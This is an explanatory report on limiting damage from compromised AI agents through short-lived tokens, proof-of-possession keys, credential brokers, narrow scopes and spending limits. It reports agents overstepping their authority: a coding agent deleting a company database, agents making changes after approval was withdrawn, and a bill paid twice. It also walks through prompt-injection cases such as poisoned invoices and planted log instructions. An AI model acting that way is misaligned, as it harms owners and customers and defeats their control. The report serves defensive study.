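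Farrell also thought thieves might find a way around the lock, because American bills required that owners be able to reactivate a phone they had recovered. London's Metropolitan Police says that as phone security has improved, criminals have increasingly posed as trusted organisations to get the passwords that unlock stolen phones, and some threaten the victims.

Phone crime in London has since fallen again, to 71,867 offences in 2025. There were 39,793 in the first eight months of 2026, 19% fewer than in the same months of 2025. Lower resale value may be one reason. The police and Apple share data on what happens to stolen phones, including whether anyone reconnects them to a network. The police give this partnership much of the credit for an 18% fall in iPhone theft over a year, according to The News International's *Apple teams up with London police to crack down on iPhone theft* (2026).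 Apple also strengthened its phones' security worldwide in 2026.

However, the decline began before that change, and the police were also taking other measures. They made more than 700 arrests in September 2026 alone. *How London police stole a march on the rampant phone theft* (Tahir, 2026) reports that they also broke up a gang responsible for 40% of the city's phone thefts. We therefore can't tell from these totals how much the lower value of a stolen phone contributed.

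### Card numbers that work in only one place

Payment card numbers are more like an agent's credentials than phones are, because a thief can copy them without taking the original. The magnetic stripe on an older card presents the same data at every purchase, so a copy is enough to make a working counterfeit. A chip uses a secret that stays inside the card to produce a different code for each payment, so data stolen from one payment can't be used to make a counterfeit chip card. But as Visa's *Secure Payment Technologies Demystified* explains, a thief can still use the card number online or by telephone, where no machine reads the chip.

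Card companies deal with part of this gap through tokenization, which replaces the card number with a substitute. (These payment tokens are different from the access tokens that agents present to online services.) Radha Suvarna, who worked on new payment methods at a bank, explained the advantage in a panel discussion recorded in the Kansas City Fed's *Devaluing Data*. Anyone who learns an ordinary card number can try to use it almost anywhere, but a bank can tie a substitute number to a single shop or to one digital wallet, such as Apple Pay, and decline it if it is used anywhere else.

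A substitute without such a restriction achieves little. Madhu Vasu, who worked at Visa, told the same panel about paying for coffee with the Starbucks app, which displayed a square barcode in place of the card number. A colleague photographed the barcode on Vasu's phone and used the picture to buy coffee at Vasu's expense, because Starbucks accepted the barcode from anyone who presented it.

The people who designed these measures expected fraud to move elsewhere. The panel's moderator, Marianne Crowe, said that hackers could still steal data from chip cards and sell it for use in online fraud. Visa predicted in its paper that an attacker who encounters payment tokens would probably prefer another payment channel or another victim. Both documents date from 2015, when American shops were still installing chip readers, so they cannot show how much fraud moved online or whether total fraud fell.

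### Do the same conditions hold for AI agents?

Lowering the reward deters thieves only if they know about it. For example, some car radios needed a security code before they would work in another car. Clarke reports that thieves could not tell which radios had this feature, so they kept stealing ones they could not use until manufacturers added a continuously blinking light. Some owners also never set their own code, so their radios kept a standard code that thieves knew.

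Attackers cannot see most limits on agents. The sender of a poisoned invoice, for example, cannot see a payment cap. Some banks already issue card numbers that work only once, only for a set amount, or only with one merchant, which would suit an agent well. According to Visa's paper, merchants cannot always distinguish these numbers from ordinary ones. A thief presumably can't either, so the restrictions limit the owner's loss without discouraging theft.

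An owner could announce the limits, but a false announcement would not work for long. After New York put more police on the subway at night in 1965, felonies also fell temporarily during the day, when there were no extra officers. Chaiken and colleagues think this happened because potential offenders were confused about when the police were there. It took robbers about eight months to find out. An attacker whose software can try thousands of agents would probably find out much sooner.

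Exact fares also worked because they applied to every driver at once. Clarke makes a similar comparison with steering locks, which make a car harder to steal without changing what it is worth. Germany required them on all cars, and the fall in thefts lasted for decades. Britain required them only on new cars, so thieves concentrated on older ones and kept stealing while they learned how to defeat the locks.

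Agents today are closer to the British case, because owners set limits one at a time and some don't know what their agents can do. PocketOS found this out when an agent deleted its database. A payment company or a maker of agents could come closer to the German result by building limits into every credential it issues, as Apple eventually did with its lock.

Partial coverage might be enough if attackers can't tell which agents have limits. On the British housing estate, removing coin meters from many of the houses seems to have discouraged burglars generally, because they could no longer count on finding one. But a burglar who enters a house without a meter has wasted time and risked arrest, while an attacker who sends a poisoned invoice to an agent with nothing to steal loses almost nothing and can try another agent. Uncertainty is therefore likely to protect agents less than it protected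 houses, and attacks are likely to shift to other targets more easily than burglaries did.

Finally, a stolen item has to be worthless everywhere. Exact fares left nothing on the bus that a robber could easily sell, whereas a locked phone still had value as parts and a chip card's number still worked online. An expired credential is less useful to a thief than either, because usually only the service that issued it ever accepted it. But a thief can spend stolen stablecoins anywhere that accepts them, and can keep selling copies of customer records after the owner discovers the theft.

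London's phone thieves could not unlock the phones they stole, so they approached the people who could. An attacker with an expired credential can likewise try to trick the agent or its owner into obtaining a new one.

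## What does a short expiry time protect against?

A thief who copies a permanent key can use it until somebody cancels it, and owners often take years to do so. A short-lived credential stops working even if nobody notices the theft, so expiry is a good defence for keys left in old files. It is weaker against thieves who act at once, and it does very little when an attacker misleads an agent whose credential is still valid.

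### From issue to expiry

Many agents use an API key, a string of characters that software sends to an online service with each request. A developer typically creates the key once, saves it in a settings file and leaves it there. The service accepts the key from anyone until somebody deletes it.

*AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards* (Artis, 2026), an article for the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance, describes the alternative. When a program starts an agent on a task, it asks an issuing service for a credential and states what access the task needs. The issuing service compares this with the most access the application may ever grant, and returns a token that lasts five minutes by default. The agent presents the token with every request, and the receiving service checks that it is genuine and still valid. If the task runs long, the agent renews the token before it expires.

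Suppose the wholesale firm's assistant needs 12 minutes to pay Tuesday's invoices. It gets a five-minute token and renews it twice.

In Artis's design, a renewed token can have the same permissions as the old one or fewer. Software can approve renewals automatically because the task and the access it needs have not changed, whereas granting wider permissions requires a new decision about whether the task justifies them. If renewal could add permissions, an attacker with a token for reading invoices could renew it into a token for paying them. Artis also limits the number of renewals, because a token that can be renewed forever effectively gives its holder permanent access.

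Many systems renew access tokens with a separate credential called a refresh token, which usually lasts much longer. Anyone who steals the refresh token can keep getting new access tokens. A five-minute expiry on an access token therefore gives little protection if a refresh token that lasts for months is stored in the same file.

### Keys that nobody cancels

The best argument for automatic expiry is that owners rarely cancel leaked keys themselves. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026) covers 10,616 publicly leaked keys to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage. All of them had worked when the firm's scanners first found them during the previous four years, and 88% still worked when the firm checked them again in August 2026. Among the 2,903 keys whose creation date the firm could read, the median age was five years.

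GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports a similar result for many kinds of credentials. Of those GitGuardian had confirmed as valid in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and 64% in January 2026. It also found 24,008 different secrets in public configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect language models to tools, so agents' owners are making the same mistake.

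Both companies sell software that finds leaked keys, but academic researchers have found much the same. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched about 10 million websites and found 1,748 working credentials, including 277 for the payment company Stripe and 181 for OpenAI. The credentials had been public for 12 months on average. Two weeks after the researchers emailed the owners, half of the credentials had disappeared from the websites, but owners had cancelled only 26% of those the researchers could still test. Deleting a key from a web page does not stop it working, and archives may keep a copy of the page. After nearly six months, 660 of the 1,175 credentials in that test still worked.

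Many of these keys are worth little to a thief. Truffle Security found that the typical account it could examine had spent three cents in the previous month, and says the typical leaked key opens "an abandoned experiment". But 768 of the working keys gave full control of a company's account. An owner with thousands of keys may not know which ones matter, but doesn't need to if they all expire quickly.

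### How quickly thieves try a leaked key

A thief can use a stolen credential only until it expires. If a token lasts 15 minutes and a thief first uses it one minute after it was issued, the thief has 14 minutes left to use it.

Researchers have leaked AWS keys on purpose to measure how soon strangers try them. CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026) describes keys planted in files on a server that looked like part of an AI system. In six cases, somebody used a key about 30 to 105 seconds after reading it. In a seventh case, it took 37 minutes.

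Keys in other places went unused for longer. Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company took 75 private GitHub repositories, each containing a key, and made them public for between 60 seconds and 12 hours. The first outsider used a key after six minutes, and most first visits came at around eight. No outsider reached the keys that were public for only 60 seconds. The security firm Entro posted working keys on GitHub, Reddit and the text-sharing site Pastebin. Cabra's *LLMjacking in the Wild* reports that the first attempts to use them came after 17 minutes on average and nine minutes at the fastest.

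The table applies these delays to short-lived tokens, assuming that each one leaked at the moment of issue.

| Leak and delay before first use | Left of a 15-minute token | Left of a 5-minute token |
|---|---|---|
| Server file, 30 seconds (CyberDesserts) | 14.5 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| Server file, 105 seconds (CyberDesserts) | 13.25 minutes | 3.25 minutes |
| Newly public repository, 6 minutes (Codatus) | 9 minutes | None |
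| Public posts, 17 minutes on average (Cabra) | None | None |

The rows are not strictly comparable. CyberDesserts measured the delay from when somebody read the key, while the other two experiments measured it from when the key became public, so their delays include the time thieves spent searching. The CyberDesserts figures better indicate how quickly a thief already inside the agent's computer would use a key. All three experiments were small and used keys that did not expire. This gave the thieves no reason to hurry, so delays could shrink if short-lived tokens became common.

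A few minutes can be enough for an automated thief. Unit 42's *CloudKeys in the Air* describes a group that, in 2023, was using leaked keys within five minutes after they appeared on GitHub. Its software then made more than 400 requests in seven minutes while setting up rented machines to mine cryptocurrency. A five-minute token would probably have interrupted this, but a 15-minute token would have allowed it.

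Owners can't count on the service provider to restrict a leaked key before an outsider uses it. When GitHub reports a leaked key to AWS, AWS limits what the key can do. This happened within two minutes in Unit 42's test, but took 4.5 to 9 hours in Codatus's. Making the repository private again doesn't help much either, since outsiders made 38 of the 139 recorded uses in the Codatus experiment after the company had done so.

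### A day's worth of spare minutes

Artis illustrates how much exposure ordinary tokens create with a hypothetical 100 agents that each complete 1,000 two-minute tasks a day and receive a new 15-minute token for each task. Every token stays valid for 13 minutes after its task ends, which adds up to 1.3 million minutes, or about 21,700 hours, of needless validity a day.

The example is not quite possible, because 1,000 two-minute tasks take 2,000 minutes and a day has only 1,440. An agent working nonstop could finish 720, which would lower the total to 15,600 hours.

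A more serious problem is that the total is a poor measure of danger, because a thief cares about how long the one credential they have stolen will last. If the 100 agents each had a permanent key instead, the keys would be valid for a combined 2,400 hours a day. By this count permanent keys look far safer than 15-minute tokens, when they are much worse.

The calculation also doesn't account for how often thieves steal such tokens. The 100 agents in the example use 100,000 tokens a day, so if thieves stole one in a million, the agents would lose one about every ten days. Shorter lifetimes would reduce exposure by at most 13 minutes per theft. Whether that is worth the trouble depends on what a thief could do in those 13 minutes.

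### Tokens that need a second secret

An owner can also make a stolen token useless before it expires. *RFC 9449*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, sets out an internet standard for this called DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession). Unlike an ordinary bearer token, a DPoP token works only for someone who also has a particular private key.

The agent creates a private key and a matching public key. When it asks for a token, it sends the public key, and the issuing service ties the token to that key. For each later request, the agent uses the private key to sign a short proof containing the web address, the type of request, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token. The receiving service checks the signature against the public key and refuses any request that doesn't match. A thief who finds only the token, perhaps in a log file, cannot sign a proof and so cannot use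 the token even before it expires.

This fails if the agent stores the private key beside the token, because a thief can copy both. Some devices and browsers can hold a private key in a form that software can use but not copy. Even then, an attacker who runs code inside the agent's program can use the key to sign whatever they like. Fett and colleagues think there is most likely no feasible defence against this at the level where DPoP works.

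Such an attacker can also sign proofs dated in the future and take them away to use later. A service can prevent this by requiring each proof to include an unpredictable value that the service has just supplied.

DPoP does not help when an attacker misleads the agent through prompt injection, because the agent still has its private key and signs the request itself. The proof covers the request's URL and HTTP method but not the amount or recipient of a payment, so a payment to a fraudster still gets a valid signature.

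### Keeping the key away from the agent

A broker is a separate service that holds the real credential and makes the call for the agent. *Caging the Agents* (2026), on AI agents in healthcare, describes a broker that runs alongside each agent. To use one of Anthropic's models, the agent sends the broker a request without a key. The broker adds the key, forwards the request to Anthropic and returns the answer. It can also restrict how often the agent makes requests, where they go and how large they are. An earlier audit of the same system had found keys scattered through start-up scripts and settings files.

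As with the wholesale firm's vault, an attacker who takes over the agent can make requests through the broker but has no key to steal. Their access ends when the owner shuts the agent down, even if the broker's key never expires. This helps with services that offer only permanent keys. But the broker holds all the keys, so it becomes worth attacking.

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested Corvic Security Vault, a broker made by the company they work for, on 27 September 2026. They ran code where an agent's code would run and looked for the credentials. The vault passed all 16 checks. The code could make an authenticated request to GitHub without containing a key, and the researchers found no key in the 20 settings visible to the code or in 12 places where programs commonly store credentials. They also sent requests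 to three websites that repeat back whatever they receive. None of the replies contained the key, which suggests that the vault attaches it only to requests for the intended service.

One connection failed for a different reason. The vault put the key for an economic data service in the wrong part of the request, so the service rejected it. No secret leaked, but an agent that depended on the connection could not have done its job.

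Sixteen checks by the vendor's own staff show that the basic design works, but not that it would withstand a determined attacker. Kenney and colleagues did not test several likely attacks, such as a service that redirects the request elsewhere. By their ratings, on a scale that runs up to 25, the vault cuts the risk from secrets pasted into prompts from 25 to 4. It cuts the risk from prompt injection only from 25 to 12, and the risk from connections with excessive permissions from 20 to 15. These ratings are opinions, but they fit how a broker works, since it protects the key and still carries out what the agent asks.

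### Lasting effects of brief authority

Expiry stops future requests but cannot undo earlier ones. A coding agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds, so a 15-minute token would have left time for a hundred such deletions. An attacker who steers an agent also loses none of the credential's lifetime to delay, because the agent already holds a valid credential and can use it as soon as it reads the attacker's instructions.

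Brief access can also become permanent. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) reconstructs an attack from November 2025 in which the intruder found working AWS keys in publicly accessible storage. The keys did not give full control, but they allowed changes to a small program that ran with an administrator's powers. The intruder rewrote the program to create a new key for an administrator's account. The whole sequence took eight minutes.

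The intruder then created new keys for other accounts and added a user named "backdoor-admin". If the original keys had been short-lived, they would probably have expired before anyone found them in storage. But once the intruder had used them to make new keys, their expiry would not have ended the intruder's access. The scope of a short-lived credential therefore must not let its holder create other credentials, directly or through another program.

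Even without a theft, an agent may act on permission that its owner has since withdrawn. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, tested this with five models on 18 tasks, such as updating a record. While the agent was working, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a fact that the approval depended on. When the agents were not told, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made an unauthorised change in 25 of 36 runs and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 30.

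In 22 of those runs, the agent could not have discovered the change. In the other 14, it could have found out by looking again, but GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in eight and Sonnet 5.5 in nine. With a notice, the two models made only one unauthorised change between them. Giving them a tool to check the approval worked less reliably. GPT-5.6 Sol used it in 34 runs and made two unauthorised changes, while Sonnet 5.5 used it in 12 runs and made 22 unauthorised changes.

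Santos-Grueiro concludes that the service making a change must check the permission when it makes the change. This is harder when one service records approvals and another makes the changes, because the owner might withdraw approval between the check and the change. In his design, the approval service issues a single-use permission for one specific action on one version of a record. The other service uses up the permission and makes the change in a single step, so nobody can use the permission twice or for anything else.

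If the owner changes their mind after the approval service has issued such a permission, the permission remains valid until it expires, so its lifetime needs to be very short. But it can also be too short for legitimate work. When 16 workers shared one program in Santos-Grueiro's test, they typically took 342 milliseconds to use a permission, and almost none finished within a 100-millisecond limit. Running each worker as a separate program cut the delay to about 21 milliseconds, and more than 95% then finished in time, provided they were not trying to change the same record.

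A single-use permission gives a thief almost nothing to steal, and it stops an agent approved for one payment from making another. It would not protect the wholesale firm if the approved payment were for the fraudulent invoice.

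## How narrowly can an agent's authority be drawn?

An agent can still delete a database with a credential that lasts five minutes if the credential permits deletion, so owners also have to limit what a credential permits. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder described the principle of least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, writing that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error.

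They recommended two other rules that matter for agents. First, a system should refuse anything that isn't expressly permitted. If somebody forgets to list a necessary permission, legitimate work stops and people soon notice. If the system instead permits everything except a list of forbidden actions, people may never notice a missing entry in normal use. Second, the system should check every request, because permissions can change after an earlier check.

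### A program with two sources of authority

A program can also misuse a permission it needs. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a case from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, which turned customers' code into working programs, also recorded which programming language features the customers used. It kept these statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare let it write to any file there, including the company's billing records.

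A customer who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging notes, and one named the billing file. The compiler had permission to write to that file, so the operating system let it overwrite the bills with its notes.

Banning that file name would not have solved the problem, because the directory held other sensitive files and some people had good reasons to write to it. Hardy concluded that the compiler was acting with both the customer's authority and Tymshare's, and had no way to indicate which one it was using. His remedy was a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file alone, and each customer would supply one for the debugging notes. A customer without access to the billing file could not supply a capability for it.

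*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) also treats prompt injection as a confused-deputy problem, but Hardy's remedy helps less here. The compiler's code determined which capability it used for each output, whereas an agent chooses after reading everything, including the attacker's text. An assistant with one capability for reading invoices and another for paying them may use the second because of a line in an invoice. It is safer to withhold the payment capability whenever the task only requires reading.

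### From the whole mailbox to one thread

An owner can sometimes narrow a broad credential before giving it to an agent. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) designed a credential called a macaroon for this purpose, as an alternative to the cookies that websites use to recognise visitors. Anyone who holds a macaroon can add restrictions to it but cannot remove existing ones.

Suppose an email provider gives the wholesale firm a macaroon for its whole accounts mailbox, and the firm wants its assistant to look into one disputed invoice. The firm can add three restrictions to the macaroon.

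| Restriction added | What the macaroon then permits |
|---|---|
| None | Reading, sending and deleting any mail |
| The action must be "read" | Reading any mail |
| The thread must be "Invoice 4417" | Reading that thread |
| The time must be before 10:30 | Reading that thread until 10:30 |

The restrictions stay in place because of how the macaroon's signature works. The provider has a secret key, *k*, and uses a standard function called HMAC, which combines a key and a piece of text into a short code. Nobody can feasibly produce the code without the key, or work back from the code to the key. Each restriction uses the previous code as its key:

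*s*₀ = HMAC(*k*, the macaroon's identifier)

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "action = read")

*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "thread = Invoice 4417")

The time limit adds one more step. The firm gives the assistant the identifier, the list of restrictions and only the last code. The provider, which knows *k*, repeats the calculation and checks that it gets the same code. To remove the thread restriction, the assistant would need *s*₁, which it cannot work out from the later codes. The firm can add these restrictions without contacting the provider.

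The firm has to narrow the macaroon before giving it to the assistant. An assistant that holds the original can make a narrower copy for a helper agent, but an attacker who steers the assistant can still use the original. The provider's software must also be able to check each restriction, so it has to distinguish one thread from another.

The narrow macaroon stops an assistant compromised by an injection from searching the rest of the mailbox for login codes. An injection is still possible, since the attacker may have written one of the messages in the thread.

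### What an ordinary OAuth scope leaves out

Few agents get permissions this narrow. Many online services authorise agents through OAuth, and an OAuth scope usually names a type of action without its details. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. The bank can only ask the user whether the agent may make transfers. If the user agrees, the agent can send any amount to anyone. Similarly, permission to send email usually covers any recipient, content or purpose.

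A bank could offer narrower scopes, such as transfers of up to $500. But Sharma and colleagues argue that the number of scopes would multiply with every detail they had to cover, and that some details don't exist when the user grants permission. If the user asks the agent to pay a quarter of a credit card balance, nobody can put the amount into a scope before looking up the balance. Macaroons have the same limitation, because whoever adds a restriction has to know the value. A newer extension to OAuth lets a permission include an exact recipient and amount, but each call then needs its own permission. Sharma and colleagues expect users who face a stream of permission requests to turn on automatic approval.

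Purpose is harder to specify than recipient or amount. Li (2026), in *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior*, describes a scientist who works on two projects on a shared supercomputer and asks an agent to find out why a job in project A failed. An instruction planted in the job's log leads the agent to read files from project B. The scientist's account can read both projects, so the computer treats the request as normal. Giving the agent access only to project A would prevent this. But Li leaves open how to set such a boundary for exploratory research, where the scientist may not know beforehand which files will matter.

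### The same request with broad and narrow permission

Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, measured what happens when an agent that has already followed a planted instruction has only a narrow permission. He recorded each model's choice once and submitted the identical request under different permissions. Comparing separate runs would have confused the effect of the permission with chance, because a model might try to delete a file in one run and only read it in the next.

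The test had 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments. In a typical case, the user asks for a summary of a report, and the report contains an instruction to delete it. The model first chose how to fetch the material, then read it and chose its next action. Hagverdiyev submitted that action with a broad token, which had no limits on actions or resources, and again with a token scoped to the task. Two further versions added DPoP or a separate program that checked the rules. The test environment returned to the same starting state before each submission.

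Five small models, with about 3 to 8 billion parameters each, ran each scenario ten times. The table excludes the few runs in which a model never reached the planted text or gave an invalid answer.

| Model | Chose an action outside the task | Harm with the broad token | Harm with scoped permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 522 of 1,280 | 484 (37.8%) | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 629 of 1,267 | 465 (36.7%) | 0 |
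| Gemma 3 4B | 636 of 1,280 | 454 (35.5%) | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 154 of 1,277 | 133 (10.4%) | 0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 113 of 1,270 | 113 (8.9%) | 0 |

The models chose 2,054 actions outside their tasks. Of these, 405 failed even with the broad token, so scoping prevented the other 1,649. All three scoped versions had the same result, so DPoP and the separate program prevented no additional harm in this test. None of the versions refused any of the 2,463 tool requests that the tasks permitted.

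After a refusal, the model got one more turn. None of these second attempts caused harm, but the models did not always continue sensibly. With the basic scoped token, Qwen3 took a safe next step every time, while Mistral did so in 54% of cases.

Hagverdiyev counted an action as harmful if the service carried it out and it was not on the task's list of permitted actions and resources. The scoped service refused everything not on that list, so it could record harm only if its software failed. Hagverdiyev acknowledges that zero harmful actions was the expected result. The experiment shows that a service can enforce a correct list against a misled model, but it does not show that owners can write correct lists.

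Researchers wrote the scopes by hand, with a separate list for each scenario, which helps explain why the service never refused a permitted request. Hagverdiyev did not check the agents' final answers, so the main experiment cannot show whether scoped agents finished their work.

A smaller test did measure this, running Llama 3.2 3B on six tasks from AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which researchers plant instructions for agents to find. The attack succeeded in 11 of 24 runs with broad permission and in none of 24 with scoped permission. During these attacks, the agent completed the user's task in five runs with broad permission and six with scoped permission. Without an attack, it completed nine of 24 with either permission. Scoping did not make the agent less useful here, but the agent failed most of its tasks even with broad permission, so it had little usefulness to lose.

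The experiment provides little evidence of how often larger models would choose a harmful action. Hagverdiyev's tests of models hosted online were incomplete and produced no usable case of a model following the planted instruction. If a larger model did follow such an instruction, the service would still refuse the request, because its check does not depend on which model sent it.

### Who writes the scope?

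People can write the rules themselves, but Saltzer and Schroeder warned that people will make errors if they have to translate their needs into a very different specification language. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* tested three handwritten rules for an invented company, such as a rule that an agent able to read the company database may not also send requests to outside websites. When the rules alone trimmed each department's standing permissions, they removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the risk-weighted total in three departments, but also blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Nearly all the blocked tasks needed only one of the two permissions in the forbidden pair, but the department had both.

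Rules written for each task could avoid this, but few owners would write new ones for every request. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write them. Before it sees any outside material, the model reads the user's request and lists the tools the agent may use, with limits on details such as the recipient. Ordinary software then checks every tool call against the list.

The agent may discover during the task that it needs more authority. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice emailed. The first policy permits only a search for that email. One item on the list is to post a summary of recent emails on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes permissions to read mail and post messages. This change needs approval because it expands the agent's authority. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, the model proposes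 limiting messages to that name. A solver, a program that can settle logical questions exactly, confirms that this change only narrows the policy, so it takes effect automatically.

One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if the instruction fools the policy-writing model, sending email would require another expansion of the agent's permissions, which the approver could refuse. But the approver has to distinguish a genuine new need from an attacker's request, and both come from text in an email.

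Shi and colleagues first tested the system with an approver that accepted every expansion. On AgentDojo, the share of attacks that succeeded against an agent running GPT-4o fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. In a second set of tests, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many tasks as before. Without updates, the first policy cut the AgentDojo figure to 2.5%. A simpler defence that removed whole tools, without considering recipients or amounts, stopped fewer attacks and reduced the agent's usefulness more.

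Human review brought the AgentDojo figure to zero, and only 6% of policy updates needed approval. But the researchers assumed a careful reviewer who would never let the agent send money without restricting the recipient. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that planted text may cause Progent's updates to loosen the agent's limits. The solver blocks any loosening that hasn't been approved, so the danger remains where approval is automatic or careless.

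In PAuth, a system by Sharma and colleagues, the services that an agent calls check its requests. The user signs the text of the task, and every service involved receives it. Suppose the task is to check whether a Citi credit card balance exceeds $1,000 and, if it does, pay a quarter of it from a Chase account. A language model at Chase translates the task into a short program, and ordinary software uses the program to work out what transfer Chase should expect. Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent cannot alter it. If the balance is $1,200, Chase accepts a transfer of $300 to Citi. If the agent tries to send $301, or to pay anyone else, Chase asks the user.

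Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, most of them based on AgentDojo. With the original wording, 71 tasks ran without interruption. The other 29 left out details or referred to another document, so PAuth had to ask the user. After the researchers added the missing details to those tasks, all 100 ran without interruption. The researchers also made 634 unauthorised calls, and PAuth asked the user about every one. They describe these calls as "blocked", but a user can still let one through by clicking "yes".

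The difference between 71 and 100 matters for the wholesale firm. The instruction "Pay the attached invoice" doesn't include the account number, which is in the invoice, so PAuth would ask the owner about it. The agent can avoid that interruption by adding the number to the instruction beforehand and asking the owner to confirm the new wording. If the owner confirms a fraudster's account number, they have authorised the payment.

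PAuth also needs more cooperation than Progent, which an owner can install between an agent and its tools. Each service has to run a language model, which cost 0.2 to 3.8 cents per task in the tests. Each service can also read the whole task. An organisation can instead run a trusted intermediary that does the checking for services that have not adopted PAuth.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* uses a small model to predict which of 15 permissions a task needs. On 100 test tasks, the model granted at least one unnecessary permission in 23% and withheld at least one necessary permission in 21%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model, granted unnecessary permissions in 42% and withheld necessary ones in 11%.

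The small model, combined with fixed limits for each department and somewhat stricter settings, removed 84.4% of the risk-weighted permissions that an agent with all 15 would have. The department limits alone removed 27.9%. But the 84.4% includes permissions that tasks needed, and the combined system left 23% of tasks without a permission they required. Before the experiment, *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* set two conditions for real use. Fewer than 10% of tasks could lack a permission they needed, and precision, roughly the share of granted permissions that tasks need, had to average at least 0.90. No setting of either model met both.

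The permissions are broad, so better predictions would not solve the whole problem. One permission, which accounted for a quarter of the unnecessary grants, lets an agent read the company database, however sensitive the data. Another lets it email anyone outside the company, so even a perfect prediction could not limit an agent to one email thread.

The attack figures for Progent and PAuth are not directly comparable, because Shi and colleagues tested Progent by trying to mislead a working agent, while Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth by submitting the forbidden calls themselves. Narrow permissions also disrupt work in different ways. PAuth interrupted users on 29 of the 100 tasks in their original wording, while with the permission classifier about a fifth of tasks would fail or wait for someone to grant more access.

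All three methods also depend on an honest task description. The classifier will grant too much authority if an attacker has altered the description, and Progent assumes that the user's request is harmless. PAuth's signature shows that the user approved the wording, but not that they understood it. Trusting the description is reasonable when the owner types the request, but less so when an agent takes its tasks from incoming emails or other agents.

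### A misleading reply to the right person

Suppose the wholesale firm lets its assistant read one thread and reply only to the customer who started it. A fraudster plants a line in an attachment that gets the assistant to tell the customer that the firm has a new bank account. The customer may then pay the fraudster, even though the assistant did only what it was permitted to do, which was to reply to that customer in that thread.

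If the attacker started the thread, the attacker is the permitted recipient, so an ordinary reply may disclose anything else the assistant can read during the task.

Most of the evidence for automatic scoping leaves out harm of this kind. Shi and colleagues excluded two AgentDojo attacks that steer an agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. They considered these attacks unrealistic because anyone who controls a hotel's information could change it directly and mislead a person too. Progent also does not address attacks that change only what an agent writes, without a dangerous tool call, so the 1.0% success rate does not cover misleading answers to the user. A narrow scope would also not have stopped the trading agent that bought shares on invented news, since its owner had authorised it to trade on the news.

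Repetition can also turn a permitted action into a harmful one. In one of Hagverdiyev's early trials, an agent paid a legitimate bill twice, and the scope allowed both payments because it did not limit their number. A payment service could count payments, but in a later trial of counting the limit never took effect, so that trial provides no evidence of a benefit. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources on agent authorisation, identify limits on combined actions as one of the main unsolved problems. An assistant may need to look up a customer's balance to answer a question, but a thousand lookups would copy much of the customer file.

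The content of a message is the hardest to specify in advance. PAuth can check an amount because the task determines what it should be. When a language model has to compose a value, PAuth has nothing to compare it with and asks the user, so the firm would have to approve every reply its assistant wrote. The firm could instead restrict the assistant to fixed replies in which the billing system fills in the balance and due date. An attacker could then do much less with a reply, but the assistant could answer only the questions the firm had anticipated.

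## What do spending limits prevent?

A narrow scope did not stop one of Hagverdiyev's agents from paying the same bill twice. A daily or weekly spending limit applies to an agent's total payments, so it caps how much an attacker can take through that agent before the limit renews. Even with a low limit, losses can be large if the owner runs hundreds of agents or an attacker finds a way to raise the limit.

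### Between the request and the payment

Ordinary software can enforce a spending limit outside the model by checking each payment request against the owner's rules, then sending the money or refusing. This works only if the agent does not hold the card number or the wallet's private key, since with either it could pay without making a request.

Suppose the wholesale firm's assistant has paid out $9,500 this week when it asks to send $1,800 to a supplier. The amount is below the firm's $2,000 ceiling per payment, and the supplier is on the approved list. But the payment would bring the week's total to $11,300, above the $10,000 weekly ceiling, so the payment service refuses it.

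To enforce the weekly ceiling, the service has to keep a running total, and it has to check that total and add the new payment in a single step. Otherwise, if two requests for $400 arrive together when $500 remains, the service could check both before it records either, and the assistant would spend $800.

A limit on each payment stops one large theft, and a weekly limit stops a long series of small ones. An allowlist, which names the only permitted recipients, stops payments of any size to anyone else.

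The owner can also put a fixed sum in a separate account and let the agent spend only that. This prepaid balance limits spending even if the other rules are set wrongly, because the agent can't spend more than the account contains. Many owners will want the account to refill automatically from their main account, but then the balance limits only how much the agent can spend between top-ups.

### Limits in current payment systems

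Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025, partly for purchases that an agent makes while its owner is away. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale and won't spend more than $1,000. The user approves these conditions on a screen that no language model controls, and this approval produces a signed statement called a mandate. When the agent finds tickets, it fills in the seller and the price and signs the result with its own key.

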